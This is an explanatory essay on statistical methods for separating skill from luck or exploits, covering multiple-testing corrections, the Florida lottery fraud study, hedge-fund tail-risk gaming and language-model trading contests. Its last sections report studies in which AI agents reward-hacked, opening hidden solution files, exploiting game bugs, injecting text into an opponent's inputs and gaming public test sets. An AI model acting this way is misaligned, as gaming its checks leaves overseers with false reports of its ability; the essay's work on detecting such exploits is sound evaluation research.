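Suppose ten agents have p-values of 0.0008, 0.004, 0.011, 0.018, 0.03 and five values above 0.2. At α = 5%, Bonferroni flags the two agents below 0.005. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the sorted values with 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and so on, and flags the first four. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests whether language models have consistent preferences, uses an equivalent version that multiplies the i-th smallest of m p-values by m/i, then lowers the result to match any smaller one further down the list.

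This procedure helps most when many agents have an edge. If none does, every flag is wrong, so limiting the false discovery rate to 5% also limits the chance of any flag to 5%. When exploits are rare, k is small and the thresholds are close to Bonferroni's. The guarantee holds only on average, so a particular list of flagged agents may contain many more mistakes. False discovery rate control is therefore better suited to deciding which agents to investigate than to accusing them.

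### The Florida lottery winners

A newspaper investigation in Florida involved both a huge population and an unknown number of trials. Lawrence Mower, a reporter at the Palm Beach Post, obtained the state lottery's records of prizes worth $600 or more. Ten people had each claimed more than 80 of these prizes. Mower asked three mathematicians and statisticians whether the ten could simply be lucky, and the four describe the answer in *Some People Have All the Luck* (Arratia, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2015).

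The number of prizes alone could not settle the question. The lottery's Play 4 game draws a four-digit number twice a day. A gambler who spent $175,000, about the price of a Florida house, on one type of Play 4 ticket and kept reinvesting the winnings would expect to win about 202 prizes before going broke.

Nobody knew how many tickets the ten winners had bought, so Arratia and colleagues calculated the least each could have spent for luck to be a believable explanation. One player had claimed 252 prizes, including 57 $5,000 prizes from $1 Play 4 tickets, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. On average, 57 such wins take 570,000 tickets. The player might have needed fewer, but the probability of winning at least 57 times with 175,000 tickets is 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

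That is the probability for one person, and someone among Florida's 19 million residents was bound to be unusually lucky. The study therefore applied the Bonferroni correction to the whole population. Even if every resident had bought 175,000 tickets, the chance that any of them would win 57 times is at most

19,000,000 × 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 0.0000012,

or just over one in a million. To bring it below one in a million, the study set the limit for each person at 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which gives a minimum of about 174,000 tickets, or $174,000.

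Most of the ten had also won other games. Write D(n; w, p) for the probability of at least w wins from n tickets that each win with probability p. If the player won game i a total of w_i times and its tickets cost c_i, the minimum spending is the smallest value of

Σ c_i n_i, subject to Π D(n_i; w_i, p_i) ≥ 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Including many of the scratch-off prizes raised this player's minimum spending to at least $2 million. The method favors the gambler because it assumes that all 19 million residents spend as much as this player. Multiplying the probabilities gives an exact result only for independent bets, but Arratia and colleagues proved that the product is still an upper limit when bets share a draw, as long as the player never won two of them in the same draw.

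The most frequent winner did not meet that condition. He had claimed 570 prizes, but the lottery recorded a winning $100 bet on one number as 100 prizes. The newspaper paid the lottery to retrieve a sample of his tickets, which suggested that nearly all his prizes came from six winning bets of $1 to $212. With so few independent wins, his minimum spending was only about $96,000. If he had bet all his estimated after-tax winnings, about $1.85 million, he would have had up to a 1 in 625 chance of doing so well. Arratia and colleagues concluded that he and one other player could just be lucky, and that the other eight were either spending implausible sums or "chiseling".

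The calculation could not show what the eight were doing, so Mower investigated. Six of the ten top winners owned or worked in shops that sold lottery tickets, according to CJR's *‘Nobody’s that lucky’–except in Florida’s lottery?* (2014). Some suspects told Mower that they bought winning tickets from other people at a discount, which is a crime in Florida. A $1,000 ticket sold for $500 to $600. The sellers may have wanted to avoid the lottery's deductions for unpaid taxes or child support. Elsewhere, clerks had told customers that winning tickets were worthless and then claimed the prizes themselves.

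*Math leads to law enforcement activity* (2014), by one of the study's authors, reports that the player with 252 prizes later confessed to illegally cashing tickets. *Lottery suspends sales at 11 more stores after Post investigation* (Mower, 2014) reports that within seven weeks of the newspaper's story, the lottery had suspended sales at 14 stores, two of them owned by winners in the investigation. Arratia and colleagues say that law enforcement confirmed illegal behaviour by the implausibly lucky gamblers, though they describe individual admissions only from "some" suspects. One of the top winners said that he had never won the lottery, and he appears to have been a victim of identity theft. The statistics had flagged his name correctly, but someone else had probably claimed the prizes.

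The strict standard makes sense given how few retailers seem to cheat. In WTXL's *Response from Florida Lottery*, the lottery said it had terminated over 30 of its 13,000 retailers, or about one in 430. Michigan's auditor found 37 repeat winners among 11,000 retailers, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Some Lottery Retailers Beat the Odds and Cost States*. Florida's figure leaves out cheats the lottery didn't catch, and Michigan's may include honest people who play a lot. If one in 400 retailers cheats, only about 17% of the retailers flagged by a test with a 1% false alarm rate and 80% power would be cheats.

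A second investigation covered 1.5 million Florida Lottery claims from 2015 to 2025. Fresh Take Florida's *How we investigated the Florida Lottery* (2026) reports that about 70 players had won more than 100 times. Skip Garibaldi, who co-wrote the earlier study, calculated minimum spending for some of the top winners in the outlet's *Close connections, big wins* (2026). One player with 358 prizes would have had to spend nearly $4,000 a day. For another, the minimum was $26,000 since 2023, which a keen player could afford, so the wins alone are weak evidence against that person. No one had accused either player of wrongdoing.

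*Algorithm for detection of illegal discounting in North Carolina Education Lottery* (Fu, Prothero and Hannig, 2023) also looked at which shops sold each person's winning tickets. Regular players tend to use a few shops, while someone who buys other people's winning tickets will claim prizes on tickets from many. Nine of 197,930 winners stood out for both large estimated losses and a wide spread of shops. Fu and colleagues simulated each person's purchases 60,000 times and applied a Bonferroni correction for 4,320 players with widely spread wins. At the lucky end of the resulting range, six of the nine would still have lost at least $157,000, while the other three would have about broken even or made a profit. These adjusted limits are uncertain because each depends on the one or two luckiest of the 60,000 simulations.

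### A biased roulette wheel

The same correction applies when an evaluator tests one system but doesn't know where its flaw is. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, and wear or tampering can make one come up too often. Suppose a pocket comes up once in 33 spins instead of once in 37. A winning single-number bet pays 35 to 1, so a player who bets on this pocket gains 9.1% of the stake on average instead of losing 2.7%.

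If the casino already suspects that pocket, it can count the hits. The hit rate is too high by 1/33 − 1/37 = 0.0033, and the standard deviation per spin on a fair wheel is √(1/37 × 36/37) = 0.162. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 0.020, and detection takes about 15,000 spins at a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power.

The casino usually doesn't know which pocket to suspect, so it has to test all 37. In 15,000 spins of a fair wheel, each pocket gets about 405 hits, with a standard deviation of 20. The most frequent pocket gets about 448 on average, or one hit in 33.5 spins, so it looks almost exactly like the biased pocket. Without a correction, the casino would wrongly flag at least one pocket on about 85% of fair wheels. A Bonferroni correction lowers the false alarm rate for each pocket to 0.135%, which raises the threshold to 3.0 standard deviations and the required sample to about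 36,000 spins. At a spin a minute, that takes 600 hours.

Casinos want to detect a bias as soon as possible with few false alarms. In *Testing the roulette wheel*, Perman observes that the best strategy for exploiting a biased wheel can also serve as a test. For example, the casino can imagine 37 gamblers who split one unit of money between them and each bet on a different pocket. Their combined wealth is an e-process. If they choose their stakes for a bias of this size, their combined wealth reaches 20 units within about 34,000 spins on average.

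The casino could instead use the first 18,000 spins to find the most frequent pocket and test only that one on the next 18,000. This needs no correction, but it finds the biased pocket only about 60% of the time, because another pocket often leads after the first half. The Bonferroni correction is more efficient when the evaluator can list every possibility they searched, but otherwise they need fresh data.

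### Choosing the best checkpoint, prompt or metric

AI developers often can't list everything they tried. A developer may save ten *checkpoints*, or copies of a model at different stages of training, and keep the one that scores highest. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between repeated runs of one agent. If ten equally good checkpoints vary by that much, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

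Choosing a metric after seeing the results causes the same problem. A model with no real improvement has a 64% chance of a "significant" gain on at least one of 20 independent metrics. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), which analyses the effects of individual edits to prompts, gives the example of 60 tests at the 5% level, where about three will look significant even if none of the effects is real.

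Public rankings can also overstate the top model's score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) analysed results for 173 models on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again. They averaged how much higher each draw's winner scored on those tasks than on all 500, then scaled that average down to match the full test. Two models shared the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Some of those seven gains may still be real improvements, but the scores alone are weak evidence for them.

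Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 models. If these models were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would overstate that model's ability by about 3 points. The overstatement is smaller because models tend to fail the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises all their scores together. This bias comes from ranking noisy scores, so keeping the tasks secret would not remove it. Using four times as many tasks would roughly halve it.

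In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions. When they chose and scored the best prompt on the same questions, its score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Luck explains only part of this gap. The reference value gives almost equal weight to every shortlisted prompt, so a prompt that really is better than the others will also exceed it. Choosing the prompt on half the questions and scoring it on the other half gives a more direct comparison. Averaged over ten random splits, these scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the same-data scores.

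The error can be much larger when an AI system also decides what to look for. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models search other models for patterns of behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. When the searching model judged its own findings, at least 40% of its discoveries were false on average with all five search methods.

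Madras and colleagues then used half of the queries for the search and the other half to test each proposed pattern on fresh data. They converted each result into an *e-value*, the evidence that an e-process has accumulated when it stops. If the search may propose up to K patterns, their procedure accepts the k patterns with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(kα). Its guarantee holds however the results depend on one another, unlike the standard Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee. The procedure brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries.

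A fresh sample works because the luck that put a candidate first does not carry over to new trials. If the evaluator names one candidate and one metric in advance and excludes the earlier results, the ordinary sample size of 6.18/d² applies. A claim about general ability requires new tasks as well as new attempts, because a model that happened to get tasks that suited it will have the same advantage if it repeats them. Testing ten finalists on the fresh sample and reporting the best would bring back the winner's curse, because luck would again help determine which one came first.

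## Can a track record be trusted when the agent chooses its own risks?

Retesting a winner on new trials exposes luck only if those trials show how noisy the agent's rewards are. An agent that chooses its own bets can pick ones where most of the noise comes from a rare, very large loss. Its record may then look steady for years, and new results will probably look as good as the old ones.

### A fair bet that usually pays a little

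Suppose a fund manager with no skill makes one extra bet each month. The bet raises the value of the fund by 0.33% with a probability of 99.67%, and otherwise it wipes the fund out. The average result is 0.9967 × 1.0033 = 1, so the bet gives the manager no edge. But the fund's chance of surviving 300 months is 1.0033⁻³⁰⁰, or about 37%. Foster, Stine and Young (2011) use this example in *A Markov Test for Alpha* to show that a surviving manager seems to beat the market by about 4% a year for 25 years.

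A fair bet that either multiplies a fund by x or wipes it out succeeds with probability 1/x. The same formula holds for a series of these bets, with x as the total multiple. An unskilled manager therefore has a 50% chance of doubling the fund this way and a 10% chance of multiplying it by ten.

The options market makes such bets easy to place. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a man named Oz who opens a $100 million hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool. He promises to beat one-year government bonds by at least 10 percentage points.

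1. Oz sells 111 options. Each pays the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% probability happens by the end of the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. At the fair price of $100,000 each, the sale raises $11.1 million.
2. He puts the whole $111.1 million into government bonds that yield 4%. This is enough to pay every buyer if the event happens.
3. With 90% probability the options expire worthless, and the fund has grown by 15.5%. Otherwise Oz pays the buyers, and his investors are left with about $4.5 million.

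Oz charges the customary fee of 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any gain above the bond rate. He has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and his expected fees over that time exceed $19 million. Before fees, his investors' average return is about what they would have earned from the bonds alone.

Foster and Young doubt that real managers do anything so transparent. A more realistic version is to sell insurance against a fall of more than about 7% in the S&P 500 over the next one to three months. They cite research that found similar payoffs in many hedge funds that invest in shares, although this does not prove that the managers meant to deceive anyone.

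### Why pay cannot screen out these managers

Let x_t be the factor by which a manager beats the baseline in year t. Foster and Young prove that a manager with no skill can match any target series x₁, …, x_T, with each factor at least 1, with probability

1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

Each year the manager sells options that the buyers will exercise with probability 1 − 1/x_t, and pledges the whole fund to cover them. The fund hits its target if the options expire and falls to zero if the buyers exercise them. The manager doesn't need to know how a skilled investor would have earned the same returns.

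| Faked excess return per year | Chance of no crash in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports would not give investors more evidence. A manager who has to report daily can replace one large bet a year with 365 small ones and keep the same chance of surviving the year.

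An unskilled manager who fakes a 3% excess return for ten years can expect to collect at least 74% of the fees a skilled manager would earn for the same record. Foster and Young (2010) conclude in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on returns alone. Postponing bonuses or clawing them back does not solve the problem unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies.

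The 2007 paper shows why penalties fail too. Suppose a manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can reliably earn an extra 3% a year could invest that $10 million privately and gain an extra $3.44 million over ten years, so the job is worth taking only if the fee is higher than that. An unskilled manager who copies the record has a 74.4% chance of earning the fee and a 25.6% chance of losing the deposit. At a fee of $3.44 million, the expected gain and the expected loss are both $2.56 million, so any fee large enough to attract the skilled manager will also attract the unskilled one.

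This argument assumes that the unskilled manager cares only about the average outcome. Foster and Young expect that a cautious manager would still fake an excess return, but a smaller one. The theorem also assumes that the manager can sell options at a fair price, so trading costs would make the scheme somewhat less profitable. A third assumption, that the positions are secret, is the easiest for an investor to remove. Anyone who saw Oz's accounts would find that he had pledged the entire fund to the buyers of his options.

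### Why the t-test fails

The usual test of investment skill is a *t-test*, which divides the average excess return by its standard error. The investor estimates that standard error from the variation in the record. If the crash has not happened yet, the average is too high and the standard error is too low.

Suppose the manager who makes the 0.33% bet also holds ordinary investments, whose returns relative to the baseline have a standard deviation of 1% a month. After 25 years without a crash, the average excess return is 0.33% a month and the estimated standard error is 1%/√300, or 0.058%, so the average appears to be 5.7 standard errors above zero. But the possible crash raises the true standard deviation to about 5.8% a month, which puts the average only about one standard error above zero. In Deuces Wild, a record without a jackpot also understates the noise, but it makes the player's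 results look worse than they are rather than better.

Foster, Stine and Young built an imaginary "Piggyback Fund" that holds the S&P 500 and makes a fair bet every six months, which either adds 2% or bankrupts the fund. Its t-statistic was 17.05, compared with 3.92 over 34 years for Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company. A chart of the Piggyback Fund's returns would make most investors suspicious, but a manager who bets monthly and slightly varies the size of the gains can produce returns that look normal.

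A clean record proves little about the risk of a crash. By the rule of three, an investor who has gone 300 months without a crash can be 95% confident only that the crash rate is below 1% a month. A rate of 0.33% is enough to cancel all the gains, and ruling it out with the same confidence takes about 909 months, or 76 years, without a crash.

### Compounding the excess returns

Foster, Stine and Young propose a test that allows for a crash that has not happened yet:

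1. For each month, subtract the return on a safe asset from the fund's return and from the market's return.
2. Estimate the fund's *beta*, the slope of the regression line of its returns on the market's over the whole record. Subtract beta times the market's return from the fund's return to get the market-adjusted return, A_t.
3. Multiply together the factors 1 + A_t for every month to get the compound value C.
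4. Conclude that the manager has an edge, at significance level p, if C is at least 1/p.

The threshold comes from *Markov's inequality*, which implies that a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. Returns need not be normal or independent for the test to work, but 1 + A_t must never fall below zero, so the calculation includes the cost of options that would insure against larger losses.

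C is the wealth of a gambler who bets on the manager, as in an e-process, but the investor checks it only once, at the end. For the manager who makes the 0.33% bet, and ignoring other noise, C is 2.7 after 25 years. The p-value is therefore 0.37, which equals the chance of surviving that long without skill. For the Piggyback Fund, the p-value is 0.14. The 0.33% bet takes 909 months, or 76 years, to reach a twentyfold gain. The rule of three requires the same time, because both methods need enough data to make a crash rate high enough to cancel the gains implausible.

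A manager with a real edge of 4% a year would also need 76 years. The investor can shorten the wait by calculating what the fund would have earned with *leverage*, meaning borrowed money that multiplies every gain and loss. If σ is the known standard deviation of monthly returns, T is the number of months and the returns are lognormal, the best amount of leverage is

√(2 ln(1/p)) / (σ√T).

With that leverage, the compound test flags a fund whose z-score exceeds √(2 ln(1/p)). The t-test has a lower threshold, so it has more power if there is no hidden crash.

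| Significance level p | t-test threshold | Compound test threshold | Largest loss of power (percentage points) | Extra data needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 2.45 | 31 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 3.03 | 28 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 3.72 | 25 | 34% |

Foster and colleagues describe the loss as less than 30% at p = 0.01 and about 20% at p = 0.001, slightly below the 25 points their formula gives. An investor who doesn't know σ can split the imaginary investment among several levels of leverage, much as a mixture test splits money among gamblers.

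Foster and colleagues applied the method to Berkshire Hathaway's returns from November 1976 to December 2010. Without leverage, the market-adjusted returns compounded to 79 times the starting value, which gives a p-value of 0.013. The average over five levels of leverage, after insurance costs, was 1,057 times the starting value, which gives a p-value of 0.00095. That would be strong evidence if an investor had picked the company in advance. But they picked Berkshire because it had done so well, and if it is the best of 500 stocks, the Bonferroni correction raises the p-value from 0.00095 to 0.475.

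The t-test's p-value for Berkshire was 0.00005. The same correction would raise it to 0.025, which is still significant. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the investor has to allow for a hidden crash. Examining what the company owns would probably settle that sooner than waiting for more returns.

An e-process allows an investor to stop as soon as the wealth reaches 1/p, but Foster and colleagues use only the final value because a manager can manipulate beta. They consider a fund that doubled its exposure to the American stock market from January 1926 to June 1968, then bet twice its value against the market until December 2010. Its beta over the whole period is about zero, so adjusting for beta removes almost nothing. By mid-1968 the fund had grown 226-fold because the market had risen, and a test on the highest value would give a p-value of 1/226, or 0.0044. The later losses bring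 the final value back down, so this scheme does not produce a significant result in the compound test.

Ville's inequality fails here because the estimate of beta depends on later returns, so the adjusted returns are not a fair game. It holds if the investor compares the fund directly with the market, without estimating beta. *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns* (Foster and Young, 2012) presents a companion test that assumes only that an unskilled manager's excess returns average zero, given everything that came before.

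### Paying an agent for evidence

Similar mathematics can be used to set the pay of an agent that is judged by experiments it runs itself. For example, a drug company runs the trials that a regulator uses to assess its drug, and would like to stop when the results look best. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) analyses what a regulator can safely offer such a company. The agent pays an entry cost C, then runs trials one at a time, deciding after each whether to stop. A *null agent* is one whose product has no real effect. A contract is *null-deterring* if no null agent can expect to receive more than C, whatever stopping rule it uses.

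Chugg and colleagues prove that if the regulator pays once, at the end, a contract is null-deterring exactly when the reward divided by C is an e-process. A contract that pays a prize larger than C for an ordinary p-value below 0.05 fails this condition, because an agent that can keep testing for free will eventually get such a p-value.

The regulator can also pay in instalments that it never takes back. It sets milestones and pays an amount r_j when the evidence first reaches a_j. By Ville's inequality, a null agent reaches a_j with a probability of at most 1/a_j, so the contract is null-deterring if

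Σ r_j/a_j ≤ C.

With an entry cost of $1 million, the regulator could pay $0.2 million when the evidence reaches 2, another $0.4 million at 4 and another $6.4 million at 8. A null agent would receive at most $0.1 million + $0.1 million + $0.8 million = $1 million on average, while an agent whose evidence reaches all three milestones would receive $7 million. Entering repeatedly doesn't help a null agent because it has to pay the entry cost each time, whereas Oz could reopen under a new name for almost nothing.

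This is consistent with Foster and Young's finding that penalties keep out skilled managers as well, because fund managers and drug companies have different alternatives to the contract. A contract that pays C times a fund's compounded excess return is null-deterring, but a skilled manager could earn the same amount by investing C privately. A drug company cannot sell its drug without the regulator's approval, so it may still find a null-deterring contract worthwhile.

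The guarantee covers only the average payment, so some null agents will be lucky and make a profit. It may also deter agents with real but small effects. Chugg and colleagues show that an impatient agent whose product works cannot expect to profit from instalments if evidence grows too slowly. The e-process must also be valid for the data. One of their examples requires every result to lie between −½ and ½, so it does not cover cases with a hidden catastrophic loss.

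The agent in this model still chooses how much risk to take by setting the stake behind each trial. In a simulation with a 70% success rate against a null rate of at most 50%, a patient agent that always made the Kelly bet earned at least 98% of the best possible reward. When each round of delay reduced the reward's value by 10% and most of the money was at the highest milestone, the Kelly bet earned only 63% of the best possible reward, while a fixed stake chosen to allow for the delay earned 87%.

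### Trading contests between language models

Several organisations have recently given language models money to trade with and published the results. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the research firm Nof1. In its first season, from 17 October to 3 November 2025, six models each started with $10,000 and traded cryptocurrency derivatives without human help. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with $12,231 and DeepSeek's model finished with $10,489. The other four lost heavily, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came last with $4,126.

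The lead changed quickly. A log in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* shows Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 up 23% after a little over two days, slightly more than Qwen's winning return. Claude finished down 42% according to ForkLog, or 31% according to *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain*. ShiZhen AI's *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%* reports that after six days DeepSeek was up 22% on nine trades and Qwen was up 32% on 22 trades, about seven of them profitable.

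The software prompted each model for a decision every two or three minutes, which makes the sample look much larger than it was. Claude held one bitcoin position through 443 consecutive decisions, so those decisions amounted to a single bet. The position was worth about $69,000, or 5.6 times the account. If bitcoin moves by 2% on a typical day, the 17-day return on an account with that much exposure has a standard deviation of about 46%, twice Qwen's winning return.

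HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a longer contest that began in April 2026. Ten models each started with $100,000 and traded currencies, precious metals and a stock index for six weeks. The number of trades per model ranged from about 200 to more than 1,000. Returns ranged from −15.1% for DeepSeek to 9.9% for Qwen.

Investors usually express the signal-to-noise ratio per year and call it the *Sharpe ratio* when the baseline is a safe asset. Berkshire's ratio, measured against the market-adjusted baseline, was about 0.67. For an annual ratio of S, the fixed-sample formula gives a required sample of 6.18/S² years.

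| Signal-to-noise ratio per year | Record needed (α = 5%, power 80%) | Power after 17 days | Power after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (Berkshire) | 14 years | 7% | 8% |
| 1 | 6.2 years | 8% | 10% |
| 2 | 18 months | 11% | 17% |
| 4 | 4.6 months | 22% | 39% |

A trader with no edge has a 5% chance of passing the same test, so neither contest could have separated skill from luck at any of these levels. Even for one trader chosen in advance, six weeks would be enough to tell them apart only if the trader's ratio were above about 7.

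Luck could also explain the range of results in the Hong Kong contest. Among ten equally skilled traders, the best and worst results differ by about 3.1 standard deviations on average. Luck alone would therefore produce an average gap of 25 points if each trader's returns had a standard deviation of about 8 points over six weeks, or 24% a year. A trader's returns would vary that much if they held positions worth three times their account in currencies with a standard deviation of 8% a year.

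These calculations assume that the models' trades carried no hidden tail risk, and the evidence is even weaker without that assumption. An unskilled trader making fair bets has an 82% chance of turning $10,000 into $12,231 and a 91% chance of gaining 9.9%. Without leverage or a market adjustment, the compound test would give the two winners these same probabilities as p-values.

Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck and that its samples were small, and HKU Business School cautioned that its six weeks were a snapshot. *When Agents Trade* (2025) was more confident, concluding that language-model agents "can indeed trade profitably in real time". The agent it singled out as most consistent had Sharpe ratios of 1.39 and 1.96 on two stocks. Its returns and volatility imply a test of roughly two months, over which a yearly Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2.4, so neither figure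 is distinguishable from zero. Another agent had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on one stock, 2.6 standard errors above zero. But this was an exceptional result among several agents, models and assets, and the same agent lost 6.9% on a different stock with a different model.

Organisers could reduce the noise by running many copies of each model at once. Wang found that two runs of the same model, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. This implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points per run, so detecting a 3-point gap between two models would take about 29 runs of each. But all the copies would trade in the same market, so organisers would learn only which model suited those weeks.

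Another approach is to give every model the same decisions. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) replayed 416 recorded trading situations to several leading models and found no statistically significant difference in decision quality. If the situations were independent, a paired test of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.12 standard deviations, so it could easily miss smaller differences.

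Forecasting contests can produce many separate results in one season, and at least one contest tests its ranking for statistical significance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. Wilson therefore does not claim that the professionals were better. They had won three earlier seasons by statistically significant margins, including gaps of 17.7 and 20.0 points in early 2025. If the true gap is now 0.26 points, detecting it would take roughly 900 times as many questions.

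## How can an exploit be told from real skill?

An agent's edge may still come from an exploit even if it has held up on fresh trials, after a correction for the number of agents screened and an allowance for rare losses, because skill and an exploit can produce identical rewards. To tell which it is, the evaluator has to change the test conditions or look at how the agent gets its results.

### Changing what only an exploit depends on

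An exploit works only while the flaw it relies on exists. The evaluator can therefore change something that should not affect an agent doing the intended task, and see whether the advantage shrinks.

| Suspected source of the edge | What the evaluator changes |
|---|---|
| A flaw in the scoring | The grader, ideally by rescoring the same answers |
| Predictable random numbers | The random generator |
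| Memorised answers | Irrelevant details, such as names or the order of the options |
| Leaked information | Access to the file, website or other suspected shortcut |

Phil Ivey's advantage at punto banco depended on seeing the edge of the next card. Mitting, the High Court judge, noted that the casino could have covered the base of the shoe, used each shoe only once or rotated many of the cards when reshuffling. Any of these steps would have removed Ivey's advantage without affecting ordinary customers.

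If the edge disappears, it depended on whatever the evaluator changed. If it survives, the evaluator has ruled out only that one exploit, and the agent may be skilled or may be using another flaw that nobody has thought to fix.

### What the comparison costs

The evaluator can run the same number of trials with the shortcut open as with it closed. If the shortcut supplies the whole edge, the two averages differ by Δ. Detecting this difference takes 24.7/d² trials in total at a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. That is four times as many as a test against a known baseline, as in any comparison of two equally noisy averages.

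Closing the shortcut may also make the honest task harder. Cutting off a coding agent's internet access removes leaked solutions, but it also removes the documentation that an honest programmer would read. To measure that effect, the evaluator needs a *reference agent* that doesn't use the shortcut. Suppose the suspect's pass rate falls from 60% to 50% without the internet, and the reference agent's falls from 55% to 49%. The shortcut's estimated contribution is

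(60 − 50) − (55 − 49) = 4 points.

This estimate combines four averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n. Each average therefore requires four times as many trials as a one-sample test, or sixteen times as many in total.

Using the same tasks and random seeds in every condition reduces both totals. If any two results on the same seed have correlation ρ, the variances fall to 1 − ρ times their unpaired values.

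| Test | Total trials | d = 0.01, no pairing | d = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 | d = 0.01, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent against a known baseline | 6.18/d² | 61,800 | – | – |
| Shortcut open and closed | 24.7(1 − ρ)/d² | 247,000 | 124,000 | 24,700 |
| Open and closed, with a reference agent | 98.9(1 − ρ)/d² | 989,000 | 495,000 | 98,900 |

At a correlation of 0.75, comparing open with closed takes no more trials than the one-sample test. But if the shortcut supplies only half the edge, the drop is half as large and both comparisons need four times as many trials. The reference agent also has to resemble the suspected agent, because a more capable agent may make better use of documentation, and its drop would then be larger than the reference agent's even if it never used the shortcut.

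The open condition needs fresh trials, as the closed condition does. Because of the winner's curse, the scores that first raised suspicion would probably fall on a retest even if nothing had changed, so an evaluator can't save trials by comparing them with new closed trials.

Comparing decisions instead of rewards takes much less data, as Ivey's bets show. In punto banco, a gambler can bet on a hand called "player", which is likely to win if its first card is a 7, 8 or 9. According to the figures in Mitting's judgment, the first card was a 7, 8 or 9 on 9 of the 35 bets Ivey placed on "player" before he could read the sorted cards, close to the 3 in 13 expected by chance. In the five shoes that followed that night, it was a 7, 8 or 9 on 105 of 127 such bets. About ten bets in each condition would have been enough to detect a difference that large, while comparing his winnings with the shoe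 covered and uncovered would have taken roughly 4,000 hands.

### Planted shortcuts

Roth and colleagues planted flaws in text games, and they avoid much of this effort because their software records every use of a flaw. Each game comes with a simulated file system. Depending on the game, it may contain the solution in a hidden file, or source code with a bug the agent can exploit. In two-player games, the agent may find the opponent's instructions, or a file that lets it insert text into what the opponent reads.

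Twelve models played 21 games in sequences of three, keeping their memory from one game to the next. On average they hacked in 17.2% of sequences, with rates ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They won 52.1% of the games in which they didn't hack. A model that avoided one flaw could still exploit another. GPT-5.4 mini never opened a hidden solution, but it exploited bugs in 40% of sequences. Its true rate of opening hidden solutions could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three, because it was tested on only about 60 sequences.

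In a separate experiment with sequences of ten Wordle games, models often needed several games to discover the hidden solution. After using it once, they almost always used it again. A test of single games could therefore miss an exploit that becomes routine in longer use.

The log shows that an agent used a flaw, but not how much the agent gained from it. To measure the gain, the evaluator has to fix the flaw and replay the same games.

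Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, found a way to close the shortcut without running the agent again. Each agent wrote a program that made predictions from a table of data, and it could check the program's score on a public test set. Afterwards, the researchers scored the same program on a hidden test set without the shortcut. In one task, every row of data belongs to a particular user or device, and

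target = learnable signal + offset for that user + noise.

In one task, the same users appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can look up a user's offset instead of predicting the target. The hidden test has new users, so the lookup fails there. In a second task, the training data contains near-copies of the public test rows. In a third, the labels are coin flips, so a program can beat 50% only by luck or by fitting those particular labels.

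Two AI judges reviewed 1,258 runs by seven agents and, on average, classified 57.1% of them as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated users, 72.5% on the task with near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips.

| Type of score | Judges' verdict | Median loss on the hidden test | Share that did worse on the hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Hacking | 1.005 | 100% |
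| Prediction error | Not hacking | 0.012 | 72.4% |
| Accuracy | Hacking | 25 points | 96.3% |
| Accuracy | Not hacking | 0.5 points | 69.4% |

Most of the honest programs also did slightly worse on the hidden test, probably because an agent that keeps its best-scoring version also selects for luck. This effect can be large on a small test. The smallest coin-flip task has only 20 public test rows, so the best of ten programs that guess at random would score about 67% on average. A drop on the hidden test is therefore evidence of an exploit only if it is larger than this selection would produce. The judges also saw the hidden scores before deciding, so large gaps between public and hidden scores don't independently confirm their verdicts.

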